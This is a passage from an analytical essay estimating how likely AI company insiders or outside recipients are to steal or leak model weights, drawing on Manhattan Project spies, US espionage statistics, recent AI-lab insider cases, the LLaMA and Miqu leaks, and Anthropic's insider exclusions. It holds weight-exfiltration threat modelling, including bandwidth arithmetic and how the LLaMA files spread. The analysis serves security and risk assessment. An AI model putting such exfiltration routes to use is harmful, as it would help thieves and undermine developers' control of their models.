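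The rate is different again if we count suspects or careless talkers. The project's official history, described in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014), records about 100 suspected espionage cases. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the bomb during the war, so the suspected cases come to about 0.02% of them. The history also records more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, apparently by accident in most cases. At the leak rate Grimes took from the NSA, a workforce of 125,310 would produce only about one leak every two years. That figure is much lower because Grimes counted only disclosures that ended a secret, and hardly any of the wartime leaks did.

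The wartime record also shows that the share of spies depends on who is recruiting. Germany and Japan could target the same workforce as the Soviet Union, but according to OSTI's history, neither got a single spy into the project. The Soviet services succeeded because many educated Americans, Britons and émigrés sympathised with communism. Most of the spies volunteered, motivated by ideology rather than money. Applying the Soviet rate to an AI company assumes that a present-day rival has comparable appeal, or that bribery and coercion can make up for the lack of it.

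Fuchs, Greenglass and Hall were at Los Alamos at the same time, and none of them knew that the other two were spying. This lack of coordination did not make their cases statistically independent, because all three held the same political beliefs, served the same foreign power and got past the same security officers. A historian who discovered one of them would have had good reason to look for others.

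### A share of staff is not a yearly rate

Dean's 0.5% is a prevalence, the share of staff who are compromised at one moment. Grimes's 4 in a million is a yearly rate. If conditions are steady and the share is small, the two kinds of number are related by

prevalence ≈ new compromises per person per year × average years a spy stays in place

A prevalence of 0.5% could mean that one employee in 1,000 becomes compromised each year and remains for five years, or that one in 100 becomes compromised each year and the company removes each spy after six months. Some spies do remain for years. Fuchs began passing atomic secrets in late 1941 and continued, with interruptions, for most of the decade.

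Compounding a prevalence over the years as though it were a yearly rate is a mistake. If each of 200 employees has a 1% chance of being compromised today, the chance that at least one is a spy is 87%. If the staff stay the same and nobody recruits any of them, the chance in ten years is still 87%. New hires and new recruitment add to the number of people who have ever been spies, but only at the rate of new compromises. If a company of 1,000 always has five spies and each stays for five years, it gains about one new spy a year and will have employed about 15 over a decade. Treating the 0.5% prevalence as a yearly rate would give 50.

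### From a spy on the staff to a stolen model

Even a certain spy is not a certain theft. To steal the weights, a compromised employee has to complete four steps.

The first is access. Dean's compromised staff have access to research secrets by definition, but some may have no access to a replica, or may be able to use one only through software that prevents copying.

Next, the spy has to attempt the theft. An employee who can send a foreign intelligence service the lab's best research ideas each month is valuable as long as they stay in the job, and the service risks losing that source if the spy tries to copy the weights. It may prefer to wait for a better model before asking the spy to steal the weights, or it may never ask.

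Then the data has to leave the building. Dean expected the best model to occupy 10 terabytes in April 2027, so a thief with two months would have to move 5 terabytes a month, or about 2 megabytes every second, day and night. To steal a month's secrets by his definition takes one kilobyte, which an employee can memorise. (He describes that as around a million times less data than weights require, but the figures he gives, 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes a month, differ by a factor of two billion.)

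Finally, the spy has to stay undetected until the copy is complete. Discovering the theft after that may prompt better security, but it is too late to recover the weights. Participants in the January 2025 poll gave a 47% chance that, if a state stole frontier weights in 2027, the US government would learn of it within a month. Dean raised this estimate somewhat, and in the scenario the government does find out within a month.

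Suppose, as an illustration, that a compromised employee has a 50% chance of having usable access, a 40% chance of then making an attempt within the year, a 50% chance of getting the data out and a 50% chance of remaining undetected for long enough. Multiplying the four gives q, the chance that a given spy steals the weights this year, which is 5%. If s is the share of staff who are compromised and N is the number of staff, the chance of at least one theft in the year is

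P = 1 − (1 − sq)^N

With s at 0.5% and N at 1,000, the company almost certainly has a spy, but the chance of a theft this year is 22%. It would be 92% if q were 50%, and 2.5% if q were 0.5%. Nobody has measured q, and the result depends on it as much as on the number of spies.

This formula still assumes that each spy succeeds or fails independently, which is doubtful for the third step. A limit on outgoing data that works against one employee will probably work against the others. If the limit has a 10% chance of having a flaw that lets everyone through, and otherwise stops everyone, the total chance of theft by this route can't exceed 10%, even with 20 spies on the staff.

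### Known differences and shared uncertainty

The 87% figure for 200 people is based on the assumptions that every employee has the same 1% chance of being a spy and that this chance is known. Relaxing these assumptions changes the figure in opposite directions.

Suppose the company knows that 20 of the 200 employees are at higher risk, perhaps because they have relatives whom a foreign government could threaten. Each of the 20 has a 5.5% chance of being compromised, and each of the other 180 has a 0.5% chance. The average is still 1%, and if the employees are independent, the chance of at least one spy rises from 86.6% to 86.9%. For a fixed average, known differences between employees can only raise the chance of at least one spy, and they raise it very little while every individual chance stays small. In the extreme case, where two employees are certainly spies and the other 198 are certainly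 honest, the average is still 1% but the chance of at least one spy is 100%.

Uncertainty about the rate itself works the other way, because it affects everyone at once. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the rival service has achieved little and only 0.1% of staff are compromised, and a 10% chance that it has run a very successful campaign and 9.1% are. The average is 1% once more:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 9.1% = 1%

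Among 200 people, the chance of at least one spy is 18% at the lower share and practically 100% at the higher one, so the overall chance is:

0.9 × 18.1% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 26%

So the same average rate gives a 26% chance of at least one spy instead of 87%. The expected number of spies is two in both calculations. With a known rate of 1%, the company usually has one, two or three. With the uncertain rate, it most likely has none, but in a tenth of cases it has about 18. Spies beyond the first don't make "at least one" any more probable, so the chance is lower when the same expected number of spies is concentrated in a few cases than when it is spread evenly.

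The example also shows how one employee's chance of being a spy can depend on whether a colleague is one. Before any investigation, each employee has a 1% chance of being a spy. If the company picks one employee at random and discovers a spy, the successful campaign becomes by far the more likely explanation, and the chance for each remaining colleague rises to about 8%. If the chances were independent, it would have stayed at 1%.

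The same correction can be applied to Dean's 99.3% for 1,000 people. If his 0.5% is the average of a 90% chance that the rate is 0.05% and a 10% chance that it is 4.55%, the chance of at least one spy falls to 45%. These splits are illustrative, but the Manhattan Project is a reason to take wide uncertainty seriously, because one foreign service placed at least four people in Los Alamos and two others placed none. Shared uncertainty could also reconcile Dean's 1% with his poll. A security professional can consistently expect 1% of staff to be compromised on average and put the chance of a spy among 200 people at 51%, if they are unsure how successful the other side's recruiters have been.

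## Recorded cases of spying and theft by insiders

Grimes took his rates from three exposed secrets, and the Manhattan Project comparison rests on four spies at one laboratory. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947 – 2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers a much larger group, 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Herbig counts people who were convicted, as well as those who defected, died or bargained for lesser charges if the evidence against them was clear. She wrote the report for PERSEREC, a research centre that the US Defense Department set up in 1986 after discovering that the Navy radioman John Walker had been spying for 20 years.

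### Known spies per million clearance holders

Of the 209, 138 held a security clearance (government permission to see classified information) when they began, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown. To calculate a rate from the 138, we need the number of person-years, where one person holding a clearance for one year counts as one.

The government began publishing full counts of security clearance holders only recently. There were 4.7 million in 2010 and 4.86 million in 2011 (Security Magazine, 2012). The 2012 count of 4,917,751 was only the third official tally ever prepared, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*, which adds that the total may at times have been higher during the Cold War. The number had fallen to just over 4 million by late 2016 (Federation of American Scientists, 2018) and was 4.24 million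 in October 2019, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020).

If we assume an average of 4 million over the 69 years from 1947 to 2015, the total is 276 million person-years, and

138 ÷ 276 million = 0.5 known spies per million people per year

Changing the assumed average makes little difference. An average of 3 million would give a rate of 0.67 per million, and 5 million would give 0.4. Counting all 209 people, with or without clearances, would give 0.76. All of these rates are well below Grimes's NSA-based figure of 4 per million.

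The table applies the 0.5, and some variations on it, to an AI company with 5,000 staff.

| Basis of the rate | Spies per million people per year | 5,000 staff, one year | 5,000 staff, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All known spies with clearances | 0.5 | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Top Secret holders only | 1.05 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Spies who began in the 1980s | 1.25 | 0.6% | 6% |
| If only 1 spy in 10 is known | 5 | 2.5% | 22% |
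| If only 1 spy in 100 is known | 50 | 22% | 92% |

The second row matters because many clearance holders see little that a foreign government would want. Of the 138 spies, 95 had Top Secret clearances, but only about a third of all clearance holders had one in 2019. If that share was the same throughout the period, Top Secret holders were between four and five times as likely to become known spies as people with lower clearances. People with access to an AI model's weights are more like Top Secret holders than like people with lower clearances.

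The 1980s row shows that the hazard rate was far from constant. Fifty of the cleared spies began spying in that decade, compared with 51 in the previous 33 years and 37 in the following 26. Herbig attributes the surge to young enlisted men who volunteered to spy for money and usually failed. Including people without clearances, the decade had 74 offenders, and the authorities intercepted 29 of them before they could pass on anything. Many attempts in a decade therefore do not necessarily mean many losses.

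Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly more cases that nobody has uncovered. Between 2008 and 2015 the database grew from 173 people to 209, partly because earlier spies came to light. Marta Velazquez, a lawyer at several US agencies, became a Cuban agent in 1983, but the public didn't learn of it until 2013. Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn had spied for Cuba for almost three decades before the FBI began to search for a spy at the State Department, where he worked.

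A company of 5,000 would face a 50% chance of having a spy within ten years only if about one spy in 28 were known. That would mean roughly 3,800 spies have held clearances since 1947, rather than the 138 known. This is possible, but American counterintelligence would have had to permanently miss more than 96% of them, even after defectors and opened archives exposed some of the others.

### Volunteers and recruits

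Multiplying a rate by the number of staff makes most sense for people who decide on their own to spy. Of the 209 spies Herbig studied, 120 volunteered, 87 were recruited, and the other two are unknown. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the 87, friends 22, and family members eight.

A foreign intelligence service chooses which employees to approach. Suppose that 100 people can copy a model's weights. Ten of them, perhaps because of debts or threats to relatives, each have a 10% chance of agreeing to steal the weights, and the other 90 would always refuse. The average chance is 1%, so a recruiter who approaches ten of the 100 at random has about a 10% chance of success. A recruiter who can identify the vulnerable ten and approaches them all has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Neither result depends on how many employees lack access to the weights.

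Recruiters can also choose people who do not yet have access to secrets. Cuban intelligence recruited Velazquez while she was a graduate student, and directed Myers to look for a job in Washington that would give him that access. Grimes's model leaves out planted employees like these two.

Recruitment by friends and relatives also breaks the independence assumption. Velazquez befriended Ana Montes at graduate school and then recruited her. Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on Cuba and reported to the Cubans for 17 years. Myers taught at the same school, which is part of Johns Hopkins University. Of the 62 offenders without a clearance, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access to classified information. Counting each of these people as an independent failure overstates how often new spy rings start.

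### Three cases at AI companies

The cases among people with security clearances involve government secrets. AI companies have a much shorter record of insider spying and theft, but it is more relevant to who might steal model weights.

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on systems that link thousands of AI chips. According to The Wire China, he copied text and screenshots from Google's intranet into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He began in May 2022, while discussing a job with a Chinese start-up, and eventually uploaded more than 14,000 pages. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists trade secrets among them about Google's chips, networking hardware and the software that runs its AI supercomputers, but does not list model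 weights.

Google's security staff noticed 66 of the files in early December 2023. An investigator questioned Ding by video, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and closed the case. Three weeks later Google received a tip about his activities in Beijing, where he had presented his own AI company to investors. Investigators found hundreds of uploads in his laptop's logs only after the tip.

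In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stand, though the judge considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", in the words of Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

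The second case is still a set of allegations. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, alleging that Li stole secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI. Li had sold about $7 million in company shares and resigned three days later. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reported xAI's claim that Li, when confronted, admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present. The company alleged that Li took its "entire code base". Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that at a hearing that September, Li's lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order but worried that complying could incriminate Li in a possible criminal case.

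xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost twice. The judge dismissed that suit in February 2026 and again on 15 June, when she ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). The rulings concern OpenAI's conduct and do not clear Li.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company put a camera in the room, which filmed one of its engineers entering and checking behind the television, according to the criminal complaint described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The FBI arrested the engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. *Saudi Engineer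 Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and that security staff found a second recorder in his bag. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. The complaint gives no purpose for the recordings. He pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng.

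Two further incidents this year involved outsiders, so they don't belong in a rate of theft by employees. In April unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, but by the published accounts they did not reach its weights. In October the security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet reported that Anthropic had confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customer details but no weights.

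### A rough rate for AI staff

For a rough rate, the numerator can be the three employees: one convicted of theft, one accused in a civil suit and one awaiting trial. AI companies don't publish how many people have access to their secrets, so the denominator has to be a guess. Suppose that the leading American developers together had an average of 10,000 people working on their most advanced models and the systems behind them during the five years from 2022 to 2026. That makes 50,000 person-years, and

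3 ÷ 50,000 = 60 cases per million people per year

At that rate, a company with 5,000 such staff would have a 26% chance of at least one known case in a year and a 95% chance over ten years. The argument for near-certainty therefore works fairly well for cases in which an employee takes, or tries to take, a valuable secret and gets caught.

With only three cases, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 175 per million (the 95% confidence interval for a count of three), even if the denominator is exactly right. Counting only Ding, the one person a court has convicted, gives a rate of 20 per million. Keeping all three cases but counting everyone at Google, whose parent company has roughly 180,000 employees, would raise the denominator to nearly a million person-years and lower the rate to about 3 per million.

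The numerator may also be too low. During xAI's suit against OpenAI, the judge noted that "a number of" former xAI employees had allegedly downloaded source code or other confidential material before leaving, according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit*. If "a number of" means four people besides Li, the rate rises to 140 per million. Most companies probably handle such cases privately, so lawsuits reveal only some of them.

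The AI estimate of 60 per million is 120 times the rate for clearance holders. Part of the difference comes from what each figure counts, since taking files to a new job is much more common than spying for a foreign state. Clearance holders also undergo government background investigations and face far heavier penalties. Ding's sentence was just under a year, while Ronald Pelton, who passed on classified information from memory, received life in prison. For theft of company secrets in general, the AI rate is more relevant, despite its weak denominator.

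### Why the known cases do not include weights

There were no confirmed thefts of weights by employees over the same 50,000 person-years, but that is too short a record to show that weights are much safer than other secrets. If the true rate were 60 thefts per million person-years, the expected number would be three, and the chance of seeing none would be 5%. Rates up to about 60 per million are therefore compatible with the record at the usual 95% standard, even if every theft becomes public. If only a quarter do, the limit rises to 240 per million, which would give a company of 5,000 a 70% chance of a theft each year.

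The comparison with the three known cases is also weak because there are so few of them. Even if half of all insider thefts were aimed at weights, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three targeted something else.

Weights may be missing from these thefts because companies protect them better. Ding's method depended on documents he could open for his job and files small enough to go unnoticed. Even at a megabyte per page, his 14,000 pages would total 14 gigabytes. Dean's 10-terabyte model is about 700 times as large, and an employee can't copy it into a notes application. Companies can also limit who may copy weights. However, the three cases are not evidence that these protections work, because the public accounts do not describe any of the three people trying to copy weights and failing.

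The other explanation is that weights have been stolen without the public finding out. The Ding case gives this some support. About 19 months passed between his first uploads and the tip, and Google's first inquiry found only a small fraction of the files and ended when he signed a statement. The tip came about a month after he had publicly advertised his Google experience in Beijing, which a spy working for an intelligence service would have no reason to do. Herbig's figures also support this explanation, since 56 of the 155 known spies who passed on information did so for at least five years.

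A third possibility is that the employees most likely to get caught are the ones least interested in weights. People who steal from an employer take what will help them next, and for someone changing jobs that is usually knowledge. Ding wanted to build a supercomputing company and had little use for a copy of Google's Gemini. An engineer who moves to another leading developer will find models there already, and stolen weights on the new employer's servers would be incriminating evidence.

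Together these points make the first and third explanations convincing for ordinary employees with ordinary motives. They say much less about a recruited spy.

### The gap between these rates and AI 2027

Dean assumed that between 0.5% and 1% of privileged AI staff are compromised at any one time. To compare that share with Herbig's yearly rate, we need to know how long a spy stays active on average. Of Herbig's 209 people, 54 were intercepted before passing anything, 38 were active for less than a year, 61 for one to five years, and 56 for more than five years. If those groups averaged zero, half a year, three years and ten years, the overall average would be about 3.6 years.

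For clearance holders in general, that makes about 1.8 known spies per million at any moment, or about seven among 4 million people. Dean's lower figure, 0.5%, would mean 20,000 spies among the same 4 million. For Top Secret holders, the rate is about 4 known spies per million. If only one spy in ten is known, the actual rate is about 40 per million, and Dean's 0.5%, or 5,000 per million, is still 125 times as high.

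Concentrated recruitment could explain a difference that large. At Los Alamos, between 0.1% and 0.2% of the staff were known spies, at least 250 times the rate among Top Secret clearance holders. The Soviet Union badly wanted one particular secret and had sources where it was being developed. A rival government might treat a leading AI company the same way. But people remember Los Alamos because it had so many spies, and the average across all the laboratories that foreign governments have tried to penetrate would be lower.

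The AI cases also imply a much lower rate than Dean's forecast. If about 19 months passed between each insider's first theft and its discovery, as in Ding's case, 60 cases per million per year would correspond to about 0.01% of staff at any moment, a fiftieth of Dean's lower figure. Even this comparison favors the forecast, because Dean counts only people who leak to the rival state, and none of the three AI insiders has been proven to be a spy of that kind. The judge found no adequate proof that Ding meant to help China's government, xAI accuses Li of stealing for an American competitor, and prosecutors have not said whom the OpenAI engineer's recordings were for.

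The absence of proven cases is a rough test of Dean's figures. For the leading company, they rise from five spies in December 2024 to ten a year later and 20 now, which adds up to about 22 spy-years. If each spy had a 10% chance per year of public exposure, independently of the others, the chance of no exposures so far would be about one in ten (e^(−2.2)). With a 5% chance per year, it would be about one in three. It is higher still if catching one spy tends to expose others, as Montes exposed Velazquez, because the exposures would then come in clusters. Two years without a proven case is therefore mild evidence against Dean's figures if companies and the FBI are good at finding spies, and almost no evidence if they are not.

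## Model copies handed to outsiders: OPT-175B, LLaMA and Miqu

No AI company employee is publicly known to have stolen model weights, but outsiders have leaked weights that developers gave them. Meta gave outsiders copies of two restricted language models, OPT-175B in 2022 and LLaMA in 2023, and the French company Mistral gave an early model, later nicknamed Miqu, to a few customers. OPT-175B was still private at the end of 2022. LLaMA was public within about a week, and Miqu within about four months. Each recipient kept a separate copy on separate machines, so these releases are the closest known match to the independent units the formula assumes.

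### What happened to the three models

Meta announced OPT-175B in May 2022. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) had built it as a counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3 that outside researchers could study. By 26 July, according to Meta (2022), more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had requested the model, and it had granted access to 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities. Staff checked every request by hand before sending a download link, and favoured applicants with publications, an institutional email address and a detailed research plan. Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) allowed only non-commercial research, barred recipients from transferring the licence, and ended automatically if they broke its terms.

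On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 57 people answered *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) by estimating the chance of a leak or hack before 2023. Their median answer was 1% and their mean 3.4%, and no leak occurred. The 1% was the crowd's final answer, when few days remained, so it probably understates the risk that forecasters saw in May. The crowd's score supports this. Answering 1% throughout would have earned about 98.6 points out of 100, but the crowd earned 72.6, so either its earlier forecasts were higher or it had no forecast for part of the period. Even so, its forecasts were far more accurate than applying Nevo's 2% to each of the 668 recipients, which would have made a leak practically certain.

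Meta released LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in much the same way, approving researchers case by case. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, someone posted a torrent of the model (a download that users' computers share among themselves) on the message board 4chan on 3 March. The AI researcher Shawn Presser, who posts as shawwn, described what followed in an interview. The torrent was slow, so Presser looked through the partly downloaded files and found a working link to Meta's own server, which the leaker had apparently included by accident. Presser publicised the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. Presser then took 90 minutes to put a full copy on another server, and assumed that thousands of people downloaded it from there.

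On 20 March, Meta (2023) asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove Presser's download script, and GitHub acted against a network of 403 repositories, nearly all copies of the first. By then Meta could no longer recall the weights themselves. A Meta spokesperson said in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that some people had tried to get around the approval process but that the company still believed in its release strategy.

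Mistral was more relaxed about its leak. Around 28 January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model. The company had retrained it from Meta's Llama 2 to start work quickly with "a few selected customers", and had given them a compressed, watermarked version. Mistral finished the main training on the day it released Mistral 7B, 27 September 2023, so customers can't have held Miqu for much more than four months before the leak. Mensch suggested on the leaked model's page, preserved in Hugging Face's *Might consider attribution*, that the poster credit Mistral, but did not demand the model's removal.

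In 2024 RAND cited both leaks when it wrote that a leading model had escaped for good at least once, and arguably twice.

### Leaks per recipient

We can compare the releases by counting recipient-weeks, each being one recipient holding a copy for one week. From 26 July to the end of 2022, the 668 OPT-175B recipients accumulated about 15,200 recipient-weeks without a public leak. This count omits the weeks before 26 July and everyone approved later, but includes any recipients who never downloaded the model. With no leaks, we can only calculate an upper limit on the leak rate. At the usual 95% standard, that limit is three leaks per 15,200 recipient-weeks, or about 1 in 5,000 per recipient per week.

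LLaMA leaked after one week, but Meta did not announce how many people had it. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked for the number that June (U.S. Senate, 2023). The table therefore uses three illustrative values for LLaMA and two for Mistral's "few" customers.

| Model | Recipients | Recipient-weeks | Public leaks | Leaks per recipient per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 668 | 15,200 | 0 | under 1 in 5,000 |
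| LLaMA | 100 (assumed) | 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| LLaMA | 668 (assumed) | 668 | 1 | 1 in 668 |
| LLaMA | 5,000 (assumed) | 5,000 | 1 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Miqu | 5 (assumed) | 88 | 1 | 1 in 88 |
| Miqu | 20 (assumed) | 350 | 1 | 1 in 350 |

A rate based on a single leak is very uncertain. Even if the number of recipients is right, the true rate could be a fortieth of the figure in the table or nearly four times that figure. Miqu's rate is also biased upwards, since we know about Mistral's early-access copies only because one of them leaked. Other companies may have lent models to customers for years without incident, and nobody has counted them. Grimes's list of exposed secrets had the same problem.

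The rate also depends on whether we count companies or people. Mistral's customers were companies, but the leaker was one employee. If five customers each let 20 people handle the files, the rate is 1 in 88 per company and 1 in 1,760 per person. Many of the 668 OPT-175B recipients were also institutions, so a per-person limit for that model would be lower than 1 in 5,000.

If LLaMA had 668 recipients, as OPT-175B did, no single leak rate per recipient gives more than about a 1.6% chance that LLaMA would leak in its first week and OPT-175B would stay private from late July to the end of the year. At a rate that gives OPT-175B an even chance of staying private for that period, LLaMA has only a 3% chance of leaking in its first week. Raising the rate until LLaMA has an even chance of leaking that soon reduces OPT-175B's chance of staying private to 1 in 7 million.

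If 5,000 people received LLaMA, the conflict is much milder. The rate that gives OPT-175B an even chance of leaking then gives LLaMA a 20% chance of leaking in its first week. For LLaMA's chance to be even too, about 15,000 people would have needed access from the first day. Meta had approved 668 entities in about 12 weeks for OPT-175B, so approving 15,000 in a week would have been a very different operation. Meta may have checked applicants less carefully for LLaMA. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak shows secure AI deployment is more of a pipe dream* cites numerous Reddit comments saying that the company gave access without much questioning. Those comments are weak evidence, though, and don't show how many people received access.

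### Why LLaMA leaked so much faster

The legal terms can't explain the difference, because Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* repeats the OPT-175B licence almost word for word and adds a clause on export controls. File size explains little of it either. At two bytes per number, OPT-175B takes up 350 gigabytes and the four sizes of LLaMA together take up about 236. Presser had a working copy of LLaMA within about half an hour.

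Fear of being caught is another possible reason, but the evidence for it is poor. Meta sent approved applicants a download link in both releases. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reported that the LLaMA leaker had left a unique identifier in the files, and Presser thought Meta could match the link to its owner by checking its list. Mistral had watermarked Miqu. Being traceable did not stop either leaker, perhaps because they were careless or expected no serious punishment.

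The models differed far more in how easily people could run them. According to Techzine, OPT-175B needed at least 16 of Nvidia's V100 chips, so almost no hobbyist could run it. Presser said that the largest LLaMA ran on a single newer A100 chip, which cost about $2 an hour to rent. The smaller versions needed even less computing power. Willison (2023) quotes the LLaMA paper's finding that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks and could run on one graphics processor. Anyone who leaked LLaMA could therefore expect many people to want it.

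Demand probably mattered too, although it is hard to separate from ease of use. The 4,500 requests for OPT-175B show that plenty of researchers wanted it. But from July 2022 anyone could download BLOOM, an open model of about the same size, so a leak of OPT-175B would have added little. LLaMA arrived three months after ChatGPT made language models famous, and it performed similarly to GPT-3 despite being much smaller.

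A third research release makes it less likely that timing alone explains the difference. In August 2022, while the OPT-175B recipients were keeping their copies private, somebody reportedly leaked the image generator Stable Diffusion on 4chan (AI Incident Database, *Incident 314*). Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* had offered the weights to researchers as the first stage of a planned public release. Unlike OPT-175B, Stable Diffusion ran on off-the-shelf hardware. Ease of use fits the pattern of leaks better than licence terms or traceability do, but four models are too few to prove that it decides which ones leak.

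### How independent the recipients were

A thief who broke into one university's computers and took OPT-175B would not gain access to another university's computers. The recipients shared no administrator, building or network, and Meta could not watch what they did with the files. One recipient's carelessness or dishonesty therefore had little direct effect on whether another recipient's copy leaked. Under these conditions, the risk depends heavily on the number of copies. If each copy has a 1 in 668 chance of leaking per week, 668 recipients have a 63% chance of at least one leak in the first week, and 67 recipients have a 10% chance. Over a year, however, even the smaller group's chance of a leak is more than 99%.

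But all recipients of a given model had the same model. If it was easy to run and many people wanted it, every recipient had more reason to leak it and more people asking for a copy. Before a release, the developer may not know how strong that temptation will be, and this uncertainty makes the recipients' risks correlated even if they never meet.

Suppose a developer gives a new model to 668 recipients and thinks each recipient's weekly chance of leaking it is equally likely to be 1 in 668, as with LLaMA, or 1 in 100,000. Over four weeks, the chance of a leak is 98% at the higher rate and under 3% at the lower one, so the overall chance is 50%. Putting the average of the two rates into the formula would give 87%. The same problem applies to the employees in the AI 2027 forecast, since nobody knew how successful a foreign recruiter had been across the whole group.

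These rates also cover only leaks that became public. A foreign intelligence service that wanted OPT-175B could have applied through a friendly laboratory or broken into the least secure of the 668 recipients. It would have had no reason to post the weights on 4chan, so the Metaculus question would still have resolved No.

### Why replicas inside a company are different

Recipients of LLaMA already had the whole file and the right to copy it for research, so they only had to decide to upload it to leak it. An employee of an AI company who wants to leak a model may also have to defeat copy-resistant software of the kind RAND recommends. The leak rates for outsiders therefore mainly measure how many people were willing to leak a model, while theft from a guarded system also depends on how many are able to steal one.

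The leakers also had less to lose. An employee who steals their employer's weights risks a career, company shares and prison. The LLaMA leaker risked losing a free research licence and perhaps being sued. Mistral's chief executive responded to the Miqu leak with a joke, though what the customer did to the employee responsible is not public. Neither developer treated its model as a secret whose loss would be a disaster. In an interview with The New York Times, reprinted by the NZ Herald in May 2023, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, called the growing secrecy at Google and OpenAI a "huge mistake".

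We also cannot multiply the leak rate for outside recipients by the number of replicas on a company's servers, because a single failure could expose all the replicas together. Using the rate per recipient could therefore greatly overstate the company's risk or, if its central controls are weak, understate it.

### Restricted copies in 2026

Developers now seldom give the weights of a leading model to hundreds of researchers. They usually either publish the weights for anyone to download or keep them on servers and sell access. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, which could use the model without receiving its weights. The unauthorised users who reached the model in April got in through a vendor, and one security chief argued that a leak was nearly inevitable with thousands of users. This is the same argument that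 small risks compound, and it is quite convincing for access to a model. But Anthropic can cut off an intruder's access, whereas Meta's closing of the LLaMA download link did not remove the copies people already had.

Some business customers still receive restricted models to run on their own hardware. In 2025 Mistral offered companies the option of running Medium 3, whose weights it had not published, on their own machines. If a customer's staff can read the files, such a copy carries much the same risk as Miqu did. The same year, Google began offering its Gemini models for customers' own data centres, using confidential computing to protect the weights. A customer's employee would have to defeat that protection to leak the weights, so a leak from any one site should be much less likely. However, the sites would share this safeguard, so a flaw in the chips could expose the copies at many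 of them at once.

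## Claude's weights in other companies' data centres

Anthropic does not give customers the weights of its Claude models, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud services and operate the machines that hold those copies of the weights. In 2025 this arrangement led to a public dispute about who could steal the weights, with estimates ranging from tens of people to thousands.

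### The insiders Anthropic excluded

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard applies to models that could, for example, help amateurs make biological weapons. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic committed to making such models "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal hackers, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic excluded states that specifically target the company and about ten other groups with the resources of a state.

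Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, also widened the exception for insiders. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. Whether an insider counts as sophisticated therefore depends on their access, not their skill.

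Anthropic argued that the dangers behind the ASL-3 standard did not require protection against these people. Its weapons scenarios involved large numbers of users gaining access to an unguarded model, and it thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that makes a model ignore its safeguards) than through theft. It added that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision".

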